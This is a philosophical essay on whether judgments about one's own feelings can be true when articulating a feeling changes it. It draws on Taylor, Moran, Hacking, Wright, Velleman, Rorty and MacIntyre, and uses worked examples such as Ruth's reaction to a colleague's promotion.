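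Moran extends this to emotions. Someone who is afraid must be able to see the point of asking whether there is anything to fear, even if the fear is irrational and the answer doesn't remove it. So a person can sometimes form or change an emotion by considering what would justify it. This gives her own interpretation a role that nobody else's can have. Ruth's friend can recommend resentment, but only Ruth can come to resent the promotion by concluding that it was unfair.

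Moran argues that some responsiveness to one's own judgment is part of psychological health, so it would be a bad sign if a person's feelings stayed exactly the same whatever she concluded about them. Taylor and many of his opponents assume that feelings can't be real, independent objects if interpreting them changes them, but Moran replies that this responsiveness doesn't make them any less real.

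Moran's account makes Taylor's claim much easier to believe, but it also changes what Ruth has to get right. If she is settling what to feel, she should ask whether the manager treated her fairly. Her rereading of the old appraisals is evidence about what she already feels, but it gives her no reason to resent anybody. Taylor's articulator is trying both to be faithful to what she already feels and to reach a view she can stand by. Moran separates these tasks clearly but says less about someone doing both at once.

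### Does Moran expect too much of deliberation?

Critics have accused Moran of making attitudes too intellectual. Jane Heal objected that factors beyond our control form our minds to a considerable extent. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran (2004) accepts that most attitudes don't come from explicit deliberation. He says he needs only the modest claim that people can sometimes reach a conclusion by weighing reasons and so come to hold it. He also grants that what seems like deliberation may be "a well-meaning story I tell myself" that has little to do with what I really believe.

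The philosopher Victoria McGeer makes a more specific objection to Moran in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2007). She agrees with him that people shape their attitudes rather than merely observing them. But she calls him a "deliberative purist" because he thinks that when deliberation goes well, a person has nothing further to do to make its conclusion her attitude. McGeer replies that a belief is a complex disposition to think, speak, feel and act, so someone may judge that something is true without fully believing it. She gives the example of a trainee pilot who knows that her sense of balance can mislead her in certain conditions. The trainee has concluded that she should trust her instruments, but under stress she may follow her sense of balance anyway, so it makes sense for her to arrange for warning buzzers or an attentive co-pilot.

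In the book, Moran compares this kind of self-management to inflicting an attitude on oneself. McGeer thinks it can be admirable. She describes Mr Farebrother, the vicar in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who pleads a younger man's case with the woman he himself hopes to marry. When the younger man later goes back to gambling, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances with her, but warns him instead. McGeer thinks he manages this partly because he knows his weaknesses and takes precautions against them. She adds that a person whose attitudes follow smoothly from his reasoning may be worse off, since he may be good at reasoning himself into self-deception.

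Moran's replies to his earlier critics narrow this disagreement. He says that people can take responsibility for an attitude they can't change by reasoning, and that viewing oneself from the outside needn't be an evasion. McGeer still seems right about feelings like Ruth's. Even if Ruth concludes that the promotion was fair, she may stay curt with Paul for weeks. By the test that distinguished Sam's anxiety from my plan to catch a train, something can come between her conclusion and her feeling. So a conclusion about what to feel doesn't make it so in the way a decision does. It gives her a reason to change, which may or may not take effect.

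McGeer offers her own account of why people have authority over their attitudes. When Ruth tells her friend "I'm not angry with Paul", she gives the friend something to hold her to. If she then snaps at Paul, she can withdraw the claim, apologise, or behave better. The account describes ordinary life well, but one difficulty is that a person who always stands by such a claim and changes her behaviour to match will become very consistent, even if the claim was false when she first made it.

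### Hacking's looping effects

Hacking was interested in descriptions that experts apply to whole groups of people. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) uses "making up people" for the way a new scientific classification may create a new way to be a person. People can then change in response to the classification, so the experts have to revise it. Hacking calls this the *looping effect* and calls the people "moving targets".

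Hacking's main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in unhappy patients. At first the patients had the symptoms their doctors expected, typically with two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Therapists came to believe that early sexual abuse caused the condition, and patients then recovered memories of abuse. Hacking wrote in 1986 that there could never be bars for "splits" as there were gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one.

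Hacking thinks it is unproductive to ask whether psychiatrists invented multiple personality or discovered it, and he separates two claims that the question conflates. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. Enthusiasts for the diagnosis reject this because they think people had the condition in 1955 without anyone noticing, while sceptics reject it because they think nobody really had it in 1985 either. The second claim, which both sides can accept, is that having multiple personalities was not a way to experience oneself and live among other people in 1955, but was by 1985.

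High-functioning autism shows why the two claims need separating. Hacking thinks it would be absurd to say that nobody had the condition in 1950, but he thinks those who had it couldn't yet understand themselves, or deal with families and employers, as high-functioning autistic people. So a new description can give people a new way to live even if the condition it describes already existed.

Hacking linked this to Anscombe's idea that people act intentionally under descriptions. The reviewer of *Historical Ontology* in Metapsychology complains that he misread her. Someone who greets a friend by waving moves her arm, waves and greets him, and Anscombe's point was that this is one action with three descriptions. Hacking could accept this and still hold that a new description adds something a person can intend, even if it adds no new action. Someone with no idea of a greeting could move her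 arm in the same way without meaning to greet anyone.

Tsou (2025) argues in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People* that Hacking exaggerated how often classifications loop. A diagnosis of depression will almost certainly affect how a patient sees herself and behaves, but doctors will have to revise the criteria only if large numbers of patients change in similar ways. Tsou thinks Hacking was too quick to infer from people's reactions to labels that the labels have to keep changing. For example, phenylketonuria is an inherited condition in which the body can't properly process a substance found in protein. Doctors can treat affected babies with a special diet, which works whether or not people have heard of the diagnosis.

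A stable classification can still be misleading. In *Capricious Kinds*, Laimann points out that feedback may keep a group of people the same instead of changing them, which creates its own problems. If a school labels some children slow and teaches them less, it may keep finding them slow. Tsou's argument works for phenylketonuria because the biology explains the stability, not merely because the classification has lasted.

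### Which relations threaten answerability

A judgment that causes its object to change can still be true or false, as long as we are clear about which time it refers to. Sam's thought "I'm anxious" is true or false of him at the moment he has it, however it affects him over the next hour.

Opening a possibility doesn't stop a judgment from being answerable to the facts either. Once people can live as high-functioning autistic people, someone may still wrongly believe that she is one, because the description can give her a way to understand herself without being true of her.

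After a change of subject, too, each judgment is true or false of its own object. But it is harder to say that the new judgment corrects the old one, because the two no longer conflict. This is a serious problem for an articulation, which is supposed to be faithful to what the person started with. If Ruth's unease has gone and resentment has replaced it, "resentment" may accurately describe what she feels now without describing what she felt at dinner.

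The clearest threat arises when judging something to be so makes it so. If deciding to take the early train is enough for me to intend to take it, I can't be wrong about whether I intend to. But I can still be wrong to intend it, for example if the train doesn't run that day. Likewise, Ruth can't make resentment of the manager warranted by concluding that it is. She can also be wrong about whether she resents the manager, because her feelings may not follow her conclusion.

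Ruth risks treating something she has decided as something she has discovered. Moran discusses a rake who is ashamed of what he has done, then notices that his shame reflects well on him and begins to feel better about himself. An observer could fairly count the shame in his favour. But the rake is using it to decide whether to remain so ashamed, and, as Moran explains, reopening that question undermines the shame he is relying on. Ruth would make a related mistake if she took her resentment as proof that the firm had wronged her, because she came to resent the firm by concluding that it had.

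## How a judgment that changes its object can be true or false

Ruth would probably have ended up with a true belief about her feelings whichever word she had accepted, but that proves little. Some notation can illustrate why, although nobody can measure feelings precisely enough to put them into a formula. Let S be a person's state before she makes a judgment J, and let f(S, J) be her state some time after she accepts it. J is self-confirming if it is true of f(S, J) because she accepted it.

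Imagine 400 people who feel an unease like Ruth's about a similar promotion. A hundred of them conclude that they are envious, a hundred that they are resentful, and a hundred that they are indifferent. The last hundred never name the feeling. The table gives invented numbers for what each group feels a month later.

| Judgment accepted | Envy | Resentment | Indifference | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
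| "This is envy" | 80 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| "This is resentment" | 5 | 85 | 0 | 10 |
| "I'm indifferent" | 25 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| None | 20 | 35 | 5 | 40 |

People who accept the word "envy" or "resentment" for what they feel usually come to feel it, while people who accept "indifference" usually don't. The bottom row shows that 35 people in a hundred would have come to feel resentment without naming it. So if the four groups started out alike, accepting the word "resentment" accounts for only about 50 of the 85 people it fits.

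Now suppose that, of the hundred people who accepted "resentment", 50 began with an unease closer to resentment and 50 with an unease closer to envy. The word comes to fit 48 of the first group and 37 of the second. If we learn only that the word fits someone now, the chance that she was closer to resentment at the start rises from 50% to about 56% (48 out of 85). If the word doesn't fit her, the chance falls to about 13% (2 out of 15). On these numbers, Ruth learns almost nothing from a good fit about how she felt at the start, though she would have learned quite a lot from a bad one.

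### Three ways to be mistaken

People who name a feeling often also make a claim about the past. If Ruth says she has resented the promotion since the manager announced it, nothing she accepts at dinner can change what she felt in the weeks before. A couple may sincerely say they knew they were in love on their first evening together, although she wrote in her diary that night only that he talked a lot about boats. They are wrong about that evening even though they love each other now.

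Such a mistake is harder to identify when the earlier feeling was unclear, but some descriptions of an unclear feeling are still wrong. Ruth's unease may have been somewhere between envy and resentment, but it wasn't boredom, just as a colour on the border between blue and green may not definitely be either but is definitely not orange.

People can also be wrong about what their judgment leads to. Ninety of the hundred people who decide they are indifferent don't become indifferent. A woman may tell her friends she is over her divorce, mean it, and then take the long way home to avoid her former husband's street. Her announcement leads her friends to stop asking and her to stop talking about him, but it doesn't make her indifferent.

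Finally, these judgments can be wrong about the world. Accepting a word for Ruth's feeling doesn't change the facts about the promotion, such as who knew about the post and what the manager took into account. If 30 of the 85 people who come to feel resentment work for firms that promoted fairly, their resentment is real but unwarranted, and calling it "resentment at unfairness" doesn't make the promotion unfair. Ruth's resentment might lead to a real grievance later if she accuses her manager and he punishes her for it, but that would be a separate wrong and wouldn't show that he had wronged her when he promoted Paul.

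These mistakes bear on Independence, the claim that a judgment can be true or mistaken only about something that doesn't depend on the judgment. Ruth's earlier feelings and the facts about the promotion both meet that requirement. Her feelings a month later don't, yet she can be mistaken about them too. The divorced woman's judgment changed her state and was still false of it. So Independence is too strong, because a judgment can influence something without determining whether the judgment is true. A weaker principle would be that a judgment can be mistaken about something as long as accepting the judgment doesn't guarantee its truth. That principle is compatible with both Making and Truth.

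A defender of Independence could reply that this moves the problem without solving it. "Envy" and "resentment" could each have failed to fit, but both usually fit, and a standard that two rival answers usually meet is a weak one. This is a fair point about what Ruth feels afterwards. To prefer one word to the other, she needs something that her choice of word doesn't influence, namely how things were before she chose and what the manager did.

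### Tracking a fact and determining it

The philosopher Crispin Wright has tried to say exactly when people's judgments determine the facts they are about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains his account through Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others, but disagree about why. Socrates thinks the gods love these actions because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the actions are pious because the gods love them.

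Wright sees the same choice wherever good judges always get something right. Their judgments may *track* a fact that would have been there anyway, or they may *determine* the fact, so that there is nothing more to it than what good judges would say. He considers only *best opinion*, the judgments people form under good conditions. For colour, those conditions are an attentive observer with normal eyesight, a fairly still object, and the sort of light found "out-of-doors and out-of-shadow at noon on a cloudy summer's day".

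Wright proposes that if conditions are good, then a thing is red if and only if the observer judges that it is red. He puts the conditions first because of a problem that the philosopher Mark Johnston raised. A red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room, and if someone switches on the light, it will turn green. The chameleon is red in the dark, but people would judge it green in good light. So it is false that a thing is red if and only if people would judge it red in good light. Wright's version avoids this mistake because it applies only once the light is on.

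But that leaves his version silent about the chameleon's colour in the dark, and Ruth's unease before dinner is rather like the chameleon in the dark. Even if her considered judgment determined what she felt from then on, it wouldn't follow that it determined what she had felt before. (The light changes the chameleon, whereas Ruth's own judgment changes Ruth, but the gap is the same.)

According to Wright, best opinion determines a fact only if the proposal meets four conditions:

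1. Anyone who understands the concept can know that the proposal is true just by thinking about it.
2. It describes the good conditions in detail, and doesn't just say "whatever it takes to get the answer right".
3. The good conditions don't presuppose any facts about which things have the quality.
4. Nothing explains why the proposal meets the other conditions better than the idea that best opinion determines the fact.

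Wright thinks that colour meets all four conditions. Shape does not, because to judge a thing's shape properly we have to look at it from several sides and assume that it keeps its shape while we do, which presupposes that it already has one. He considers avoiding this by having several people look at once from different sides, but measuring with a ruler could still show that they are all wrong, and we know only from experience that looking and measuring usually agree. Pain meets the first three conditions but not the last. People who understand what pain is are right about their own pain because they feel it directly, which explains their accuracy without supposing that judging themselves to be in pain puts them in pain.

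Intention is closer to Ruth's case. It seems that someone who understands what an intention is, pays attention and isn't deceiving herself will intend to go shopping if and only if she judges that she does. But "isn't deceiving herself" seems to mean "whatever it takes to get the answer right". So instead of making the absence of self-deception a condition, Wright assumes it by default. We take people at their word about what they intend unless their conduct gives us a reason not to. On this view a person's judgment determines her intention, but evidence of self-deception can override that judgment.

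Ruth's friend would probably take Ruth's word about her feelings too. But the friend should give her word less weight for some feelings than for others. Many people would rather not find that they are envious, so they have a motive to hide it from themselves. Few people have such a motive when they intend to go shopping.

Wright doesn't think the approach works for moral qualities. His example is the judgment that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. A good judge would know Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, and would make no mistakes of fact or logic. She would also have to be a morally suitable person, and we can't say who is suitable without relying on moral facts, perhaps including facts about which remarks are insensitive. This violates the third condition. It may also violate the second, if "morally suitable" just means "likely to get it right". The judgment that the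 promotion was unfair has the same problem, since its best judge would have to be fair-minded.

So Wright's view doesn't support Ruth if she thinks her verdict makes the promotion unfair. On his view, even the verdict of a panel of excellent judges couldn't make it unfair. Simon Blackburn, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly says that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, that would only show that "everybody has deteriorated".

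Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, holds that moral judgments could be true without tracking facts as judgments of shape do. He suggests that a moral judgment could be true by being *superassertible*, which means that some body of information justifies it and that it stays justified however much anyone adds to or improves that information. He compares morality with comedy, where it makes little sense to suppose that a joke is funny but that no human being could ever tell. He thinks many people would say the same about moral qualities. On this view, "the promotion was unfair" is true if it would stay justified whatever anyone learned and however much more careful moral thought they gave it.

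A judgment can shape the evidence used to test it. Whichever word Ruth settles on to describe her feelings, what she does afterwards will tend to support it. The different judgments she could make don't contradict each other as long as each is only about what she feels afterwards. But if a judgment is also about how she felt before, it must also hold up against evidence from before she made it.

According to Wright, a realist would also have to show that moral facts can explain things without anybody first recognising those facts. If a pond is frozen, the ice explains why people believe that it is frozen, but also why the goldfish stay near the bottom, why someone slips on the surface, and why a thermometer placed there reads zero. Wright finds it hard to think of anything that a moral obligation explains unless somebody first recognises the obligation. A realist might answer that unfair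 promotions drive good staff away even at firms where nobody thinks about fairness. Wright could reply that the lack of a chance to apply drives them away, and that the unfairness explains nothing further.

Wright applies this test to moral facts, but Ruth's feelings also meet it fairly well. Her unease explains things she did before she had a word for it, so there was already something for her opinion to be right or wrong about.

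*Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of lecture notes, sets out a more general objection to Wright from Johnston. Suppose that John believes an apple is red because it is red. If being red is equivalent to being something that people would judge red under good conditions, we should be able to swap one for the other in that explanation. But saying that John believes the apple is red because people like him would believe it was red hardly explains his belief. According to the notes, the argument is convincing if we can always swap equivalents in an explanation. I'm not sure that we can, or that the result is as bad as it sounds. "The glass broke because it was fragile" becomes "the glass broke because it was the kind of thing that breaks when dropped", which sounds empty, but we still learn from it that the glass didn't need a hard blow to break.

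An objection from Paul Boghossian, described in the same notes, seems harder to answer. A judgment must already have a content before it can determine anything, so people's judgments can't determine all the facts about the contents of their minds, which include the contents of those judgments. This limits how much of herself anyone could create by describing herself. It doesn't count against Taylor's view, which is only that articulations partly shape what they articulate.

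Miller (2009), in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention*, argues that Wright's defence of his view about intention proves too much, because it would also make shape depend on judgment. We presume that people aren't deceiving themselves, but we also presume that a table keeps its shape while we walk round it. If Wright may drop the first condition because we presume it holds, he needs to explain why he may not drop the second.

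### Predictions that make themselves true

Nadia is in a café, deciding between soup and salad. If she concludes "I'll have the soup", she will order soup and her conclusion will be true. The same goes for "I'll have the salad". She is having only one of them, so the two conclusions are incompatible, but whichever she reaches will be true.

The philosopher David Velleman discussed cases like this in "Epistemic Freedom" (1989). Holton's metaphysics course notes, *Free Will XV*, explain that Velleman takes an intention to be a kind of belief. To intend to do something is to believe that you will do it because of that very belief. A person with such beliefs can sometimes affirm any one of several incompatible propositions and be correct.

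Velleman thought that this helps to explain why people feel free. When I ask whether it rained last night, I can correctly give only one answer. When Nadia asks what she will eat, she can correctly give either of two, and she may infer, invalidly, that nothing yet determines which will happen. The state of her brain may already make it certain that she will say "soup", but if she had said "salad", she would still have been right. She can therefore be free in what she may affirm even if her choice has ordinary causes.

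Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, places Velleman among several philosophers who explain apparent freedom by a gap between a person's evidence and her decision. In her example, Tamsin is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading, and nothing she believes then compels her to decide either way. The group also includes the philosopher James Joyce. In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, he argues that a person's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling, and uses this to explain why assigning probabilities to the options she is choosing between is less paradoxical than it seems.

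One might doubt how much the self-fulfilling belief explains. Being entitled to believe that she will have soup doesn't make Nadia able to believe it. She can easily come to believe it because she can decide to have soup, so the explanation seems to lie in her decision rather than her belief. Ruth can't settle her feelings by deciding.

Nadia also has no earlier fact about the salad to get right. Ruth may have one about her envy, since somebody could object that she was really envious all along. So if Ruth has Velleman's freedom at all, she has it only about what she will feel from now on.

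Even so, his account shows what it means for truth to come too easily. Either of Nadia's conclusions would be true, so truth gives her no reason to prefer the soup. She has to decide by how hungry she is, or by what the soup is like here. Similarly, Ruth can't choose between "envy" and "resentment" by asking which will come to fit her.

This doesn't mean that Ruth ought to keep prediction and decision apart. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) opposes the idea, which philosophers inherited from Kant, that the two belong to separate standpoints and that anyone who combines them is guilty of something like bad faith. It focuses on happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. Suppose a man predicts that he will visit his sister in hospital because she is frightened and he loves her. His prediction rests on the same facts as his decision, and there is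 nothing suspicious about it. In the same way, Ruth might predict that she will resent the promotion because she has learned that the manager hid the vacancy from her. Her prediction would be much more suspicious if she made it only because her friend had told her that she felt resentment.

Velleman later extended the idea from single choices to the stories people tell about themselves. *Moving Stories* (Ward 2019) describes Velleman's example of Gilbert, a robot that produces a running commentary on its own activities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested that the self is just the fictional hero of such a commentary. Velleman replied that the commentary can also guide what Gilbert does next. If Gilbert announces a trip to the closet for fresh batteries, its memory of the announcement can lead it to go when one of its subroutines favours going and another favours saving energy. In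 Velleman's words, the autobiography and the behaviour it narrates are "mutually determining".

Velleman first thought that people who shape their behaviour to fit such stories are trying to act consistently with their beliefs and plans. He later decided that making sense as a story is different from consistency. As Ward explains, a story arouses an emotion, complicates it and then resolves it, and people want the same from their own lives. This could explain why a doctoral student who would be better off quitting carries on with her thesis. If she gives up halfway, the story of those years has no ending, and she may never be able to say what they were about.

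Velleman's account of how people make sense of themselves also gives a reason to distrust some of the sense they make. "The loyal employee whom the firm overlooked" is a better story than "I was a bit jealous of Paul for a few weeks", because it has a villain and sets up a scene in which Ruth finally speaks up. If that attracts her to the story, she may accept it whether or not it is true, and then keep it going by trying to act consistently with it. Similarly, Gilbert's announcement comes true when the robot reaches the closet, even if the old batteries were still full and it had no need to go.

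### Rorty on redescription

Richard Rorty thought philosophers should stop looking for something that our descriptions have to be faithful to. He opens his London Review of Books essay *The Contingency of Language* with the idea that people make truth rather than find it, which he says began to take hold in Europe about two hundred years earlier. In his account, the French Revolution showed that people could replace their whole vocabulary of social relations almost overnight, and the Romantic poets showed what could happen when artists thought of art as self-creation instead of imitation.

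Rorty had already attacked the opposite idea in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979). According to the philosopher Wolfgang Welsch, Rorty's target is a model that has guided philosophy since the seventeenth century. In this model, the mind is a mirror that should reproduce reality as accurately as possible, and philosophers' job is to polish it.

Rorty argued that only sentences can be true or false, and that people make sentences and the languages they belong to. He didn't deny that there is a world outside our minds. Once we have the language of chess, the position on the board can settle whether Black has won. But he thought that nothing in the world could settle in the same way which whole vocabulary to adopt, because we would have to use some vocabulary to make the comparison. He called replacing one vocabulary with another *redescription*, and thought that a good redescription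 gives people new things to do and to want.

He could accept everything in the table of invented numbers. In a language that has the words "envy" and "resentment", Ruth can certainly pick the wrong one. But he would deny that such a language is closer to what her unease really was than a language with quite different words would be. If a therapist or a novelist offered her a new way of talking about herself and it helped her live better, he would see no further question about whether it was faithful.

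According to a critic in Partisan Review (1996), Rorty disputed what he took to be Taylor's view, that a person's own vocabulary is always the best one for understanding what that person is doing. The critic objects that when Rorty redescribes the fear of death that the poet Philip Larkin wrote about in terms of Rorty's own theory, he in effect tells Larkin how he ought to feel about dying. Rorty's defence, as the critic reports it, is that all intellectuals redescribe people, and the critic replies that this doesn't make the practice admirable.

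The complaint about Larkin is partly about manners, and Rorty's view could survive it. He is also right that people don't always understand themselves best, as Ruth's friend may have noticed. What Rorty says about cruelty raises a more serious difficulty. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), he admits that redescription can humiliate people, as when an adult calls a child's most treasured possessions trash. He also says that pain doesn't depend on language, and that people who are suffering badly may have no words for it. But then describing pain doesn't create it, and a description can leave it out. If a landlord calls an eviction "releasing a unit" and teaches everyone in his office to talk that way, the family will still be on the pavement with their furniture.

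Rorty could answer that "leaving something out" is a criticism only for people who already care about suffering, and that no fact could force the landlord to care. He may be right, but a description can leave out the family's suffering whether or not the landlord minds, and Rorty's view about vocabularies addresses only whether the landlord minds. Similarly, Ruth's manager either advertised the post or didn't. Any language with words for jobs and notices can state that fact, and it counts against some descriptions of the promotion, however useful Ruth finds them.

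Welsch thinks some of Rorty's points can be defended better than Rorty defended them, and two do seem to survive. First, when Ruth checks the word "resentment" against her memories, she has to describe the memories too, and those descriptions may have gone wrong in the same way as the word. She can compare one description with another, but never with a feeling that has no words attached. Second, the feeling that was there before the judgment sometimes leaves a real choice of words. A man whose wife has died after a long illness may feel something on the night of her death that he could call "relief" or "exhaustion". Both words may be faithful to it, and the one he chooses may shape how he grieves. Rorty would say he is making something that night, and that seems right. But if he chooses "exhaustion" only because he couldn't bear to have felt relief, he is hiding something he already half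 knew.

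## Consistency and criticism as tests of a moral articulation

A widower who can't bear to have felt relief may call it exhaustion and never find out that he was wrong. His friends will tell him to rest, he will take their advice, and after a year he will mostly remember being tired. To discover a mistake like this, people need a test that can reject what they have already accepted. There are several such tests, and some are much harder to pass than others.

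### Agreement among a person's own judgments

Self-consistency is the easiest test to pass, because it requires only that a person's judgments don't contradict one another. Someone who says that she has forgiven her brother and that she hopes he never has another happy day has to give up at least one of these claims, but she can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

A settled self-deception usually contains no contradiction. Suppose Martin makes his daughter Elsie practise the piano for three hours a day and calls this devotion to her happiness. She cries, but he thinks all serious children cry over scales. She asks to stop, but he is sure she will thank him later. His real motive is that he failed the music college entrance exam at eighteen and has never got over it. His beliefs about himself are consistent because he has had years to explain away any evidence against them.

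Like Ruth's word, "devotion" may also be self-confirming, since Martin now gives up his weekends to drive Elsie to competitions.

### Feelings and episodes left unexplained

Martin's account looks weaker because it doesn't explain how he responds to Elsie. He loses his temper when she plays badly in front of the neighbours but hardly notices when she plays badly at home. When she made the school swimming team and came home delighted, he felt flat. He has never asked her which pieces she likes. We would expect all of this if he wanted her to succeed where he had failed, but not if he cared mainly about her happiness.

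Martin can explain each episode away. He was tired when the neighbours came, and he worries that swimming will hurt her schoolwork. But he needs a new excuse every time, while the rival account explains all the episodes with one idea.

The check depends on someone remembering the awkward episodes, which Martin has good reasons to forget and Elsie may remember better. As with Ruth, the most useful episodes are those from before he settled on a word.

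An unexplained feeling is a reason to re-examine an articulation, but it doesn't refute the articulation, because people can go on feeling guilt or shame that their situation doesn't warrant. But it is sometimes the first sign that the accepted words leave something out. Mark Hopwood, writing in the same symposium as Gehrman, quotes a passage in which Congdon counts experiences of suffering, humiliation, anger and domination among the facts that can justify moral criticism before anyone has the right concept for them.

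Martin might also accept the rival account without embarrassment, saying that of course he wants Elsie to have the career he missed, and that parents are entitled to want such things. He would then have stopped deceiving himself, but his sister, who thinks he is using the child, would still disagree with him. They might share no standard for what parents are entitled to want.

### Comparing a move with its reverse

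In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), Taylor argues that people despair too quickly of settling disagreements like this one. They assume that a rational argument needs *criteria*, by which he means considerations that both sides must acknowledge and that suffice to show which side is right. In a deep disagreement, no consideration meets both conditions, because one side rejects any that would settle the matter.

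Taylor calls arguments that try to prove a conclusion from the ground up *apodeictic*. He contrasts them with *ad hominem* arguments, by which he means arguments that start from what an opponent already accepts or couldn't reject with a clear head, rather than the usual attacks on character. He points out that even Nazi apologists didn't openly reject the ban on killing human beings. They claimed that their victims weren't really human, had committed terrible crimes, or threatened everyone else. Critics can refute these claims without proving that murder is wrong.

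One could object that such arguments show only what people are committed to, not what they ought to do. A smoker who can't help wanting cigarettes has no duty to smoke. Meijer explains that Taylor thinks this objection applies only to weak evaluation. If Martin can't make sense of his own judgments about good and bad parents without caring what Elsie wants, that counts for more than a craving does. Still, people might be unable to give up a standard they are wrong to hold, so the argument shows what Martin must answer to by his own standards but doesn't prove that those standards are good.

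Two people may also share too little for one of them to find a premise that the other accepts. Taylor's proposal for these cases is to compare the move from one view to the other with the move back. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that one person holds view X, another recommends view Y, and no standard that both accept is enough to decide between them.
2. They can still ask whether moving from X to Y would be a gain in understanding.
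3. It would be a gain if Y explained difficulties that supporters of X couldn't resolve, or if Y had a success that they had to recognise but couldn't explain. It would also be a gain if the move itself cleared up a confusion or brought in something relevant that they had ignored.
4. If nobody can tell an equally convincing story about moving from Y to X, the comparison favours Y.
5. So someone who holds X has a reason to move to Y, even if Y is partly wrong and a later view turns out to be better than both.

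Taylor illustrates the third step mainly from the history of science. Followers of Aristotle thought that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they had trouble explaining why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. They looked for something that was still pushing the ball in flight. On Galileo's view, a moving body doesn't need a push to keep moving. This explains the cannonball, and it also explains why the Aristotelians searched for so long and found nothing. Nobody could give a similar account of how physicists might progress from Galileo's view to Aristotle's.

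A success can also challenge the views of people who don't consider it a success. Many thinkers before Galileo wanted science to show human beings their proper place in a meaningful order, and better machines were irrelevant to that aim. But they also assumed that practical tinkering would never achieve much, so they couldn't explain its later success. Taylor thinks they would have had to take that success seriously, because everyone already recognises that a person who can find her way about and get things done understands something.

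Taylor finds a similar change in attitudes to punishment. In the mid-eighteenth century, a French crowd watched executioners torture a man to death for parricide. Taylor thinks the spectators recognised that suffering was bad, but believed that a terrible crime had upset the order of the cosmos and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. Once people stopped believing in that order, they lost their reason for setting aside the badness of suffering.

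Sometimes we can see directly that a change of view reduces error. A man thinks he sees a pink elephant in a classroom, so he rubs his eyes, looks again, and sees a pink elephant with yellow spots. He trusts the second look, even though what he now believes is far less likely, because he knows that looking carefully reduces mistakes. Taylor thinks people can improve their understanding of themselves in the same way. Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that love rules out resentment. When he realises that it doesn't, he becomes sure that he loves her, and he trusts his new view because he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

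Taylor takes the idea of comparing transitions from MacIntyre (2006), *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, first published in 1977. MacIntyre begins with ordinary people who suddenly find that their evidence doesn't mean what they thought it did. A man believes his employers and colleagues value him highly, and then they fire him. Someone falls out of love and can't understand how she could have been so wrong about the other person. MacIntyre calls this an *epistemological crisis*. Ruth had a mild one when she learned of Paul's promotion, because she could no longer tell what eight years of good appraisals had meant.

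In *More about MacIntyre*, Corfield (2006) quotes MacIntyre's view that people resolve such a crisis by constructing a new narrative, which has to explain both how they could reasonably have held their old beliefs and how those beliefs could have misled them so badly. This is more demanding than explaining the facts from scratch. If Ruth decides that the firm never valued her, she has to explain the appraisals, perhaps by supposing that her manager praised everyone because he disliked arguments.

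MacIntyre thinks people can never claim to have more than the "best account which anyone has been able to give so far". He contrasts Hamlet, whose standards of truth are in doubt, with Jane Austen's Emma, who discovers that she has misjudged her friend Harriet's social position and adopts Mr Knightley's view instead. Nothing in the novel suggests that Mr Knightley's view might need correcting too. MacIntyre complains that philosophers have usually been like Emma.

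A change of view can feel like clearing up a confusion when it isn't, which is a problem for applying these tests to articulations. Taylor's example of a boy called Pete is less reassuring than he intends. Pete, the eldest child, screamed at his parents and bullied his younger siblings. His parents told a social worker that he felt cheated of his rights. Pete now describes his old feelings the same way, and thinks he had a confused belief that the eldest deserves more, which he dropped as soon as he saw it clearly.

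Pete may have overcome a confusion, but he got this description from his parents, who had much to gain from a quieter house. If they had treated him unfairly, he may have learned to call a reasonable complaint a confusion, and he would be just as confident that he had grown up. Taylor stipulates that Pete has overcome an error, but a real Pete would have to find out whether he had. It would help to know whether he used to demand the biggest bedroom because he was the eldest, or whether he complained about things that an outsider would also have thought unfair.

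Choi (2010) raises a related difficulty in *Political Theory After the Interpretive Turn*. People partly remake themselves by interpreting themselves, so a false picture of human life might become truer if enough people lived by it. Choi concludes that besides showing that the picture of people as detached, calculating selves is false, Taylor needs a moral argument that living that way would be bad.

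### Criticism from within a way of life

One way to argue that a way of life is bad is to show that it fails by its own standards. Philosophers call this *immanent critique*, an idea Rahel Jaeggi has developed. It differs both from judging people by a standard they reject and from complaining that they don't do what they say.

The monks in an imaginary monastery keep a rule of silence in order to live as brothers. A visitor who thinks everyone should marry could criticise them from outside. A monk who hears the abbot gossiping could criticise him for breaking the rule. But if everyone keeps the rule, and as a result nobody notices that one of the monks is in despair, stricter silence would make this worse. The monks would have to change the rule, and in doing so they might change their minds about what living as brothers requires.

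This is why immanent critique can go further than a charge of hypocrisy. Jaeggi (2015), in *Towards an immanent critique of forms of life*, treats forms of life as attempts to solve historically specific problems, and draws the standards for criticising them from that task. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Kritik von Lebensformen* adds that, for her, the people the critic addresses are ultimately also the critics. The monks must therefore be able to see for themselves that silence is failing them, though someone has to show them.

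In *Précis*, Jaeggi (2025) explains progress along the same lines. She grants that antibiotics were an advance but denies that technical advances automatically bring moral ones. She argues that progress has no fixed destination and that societies make progress by learning from crises, including those in which their usual ways of solving problems stop working.

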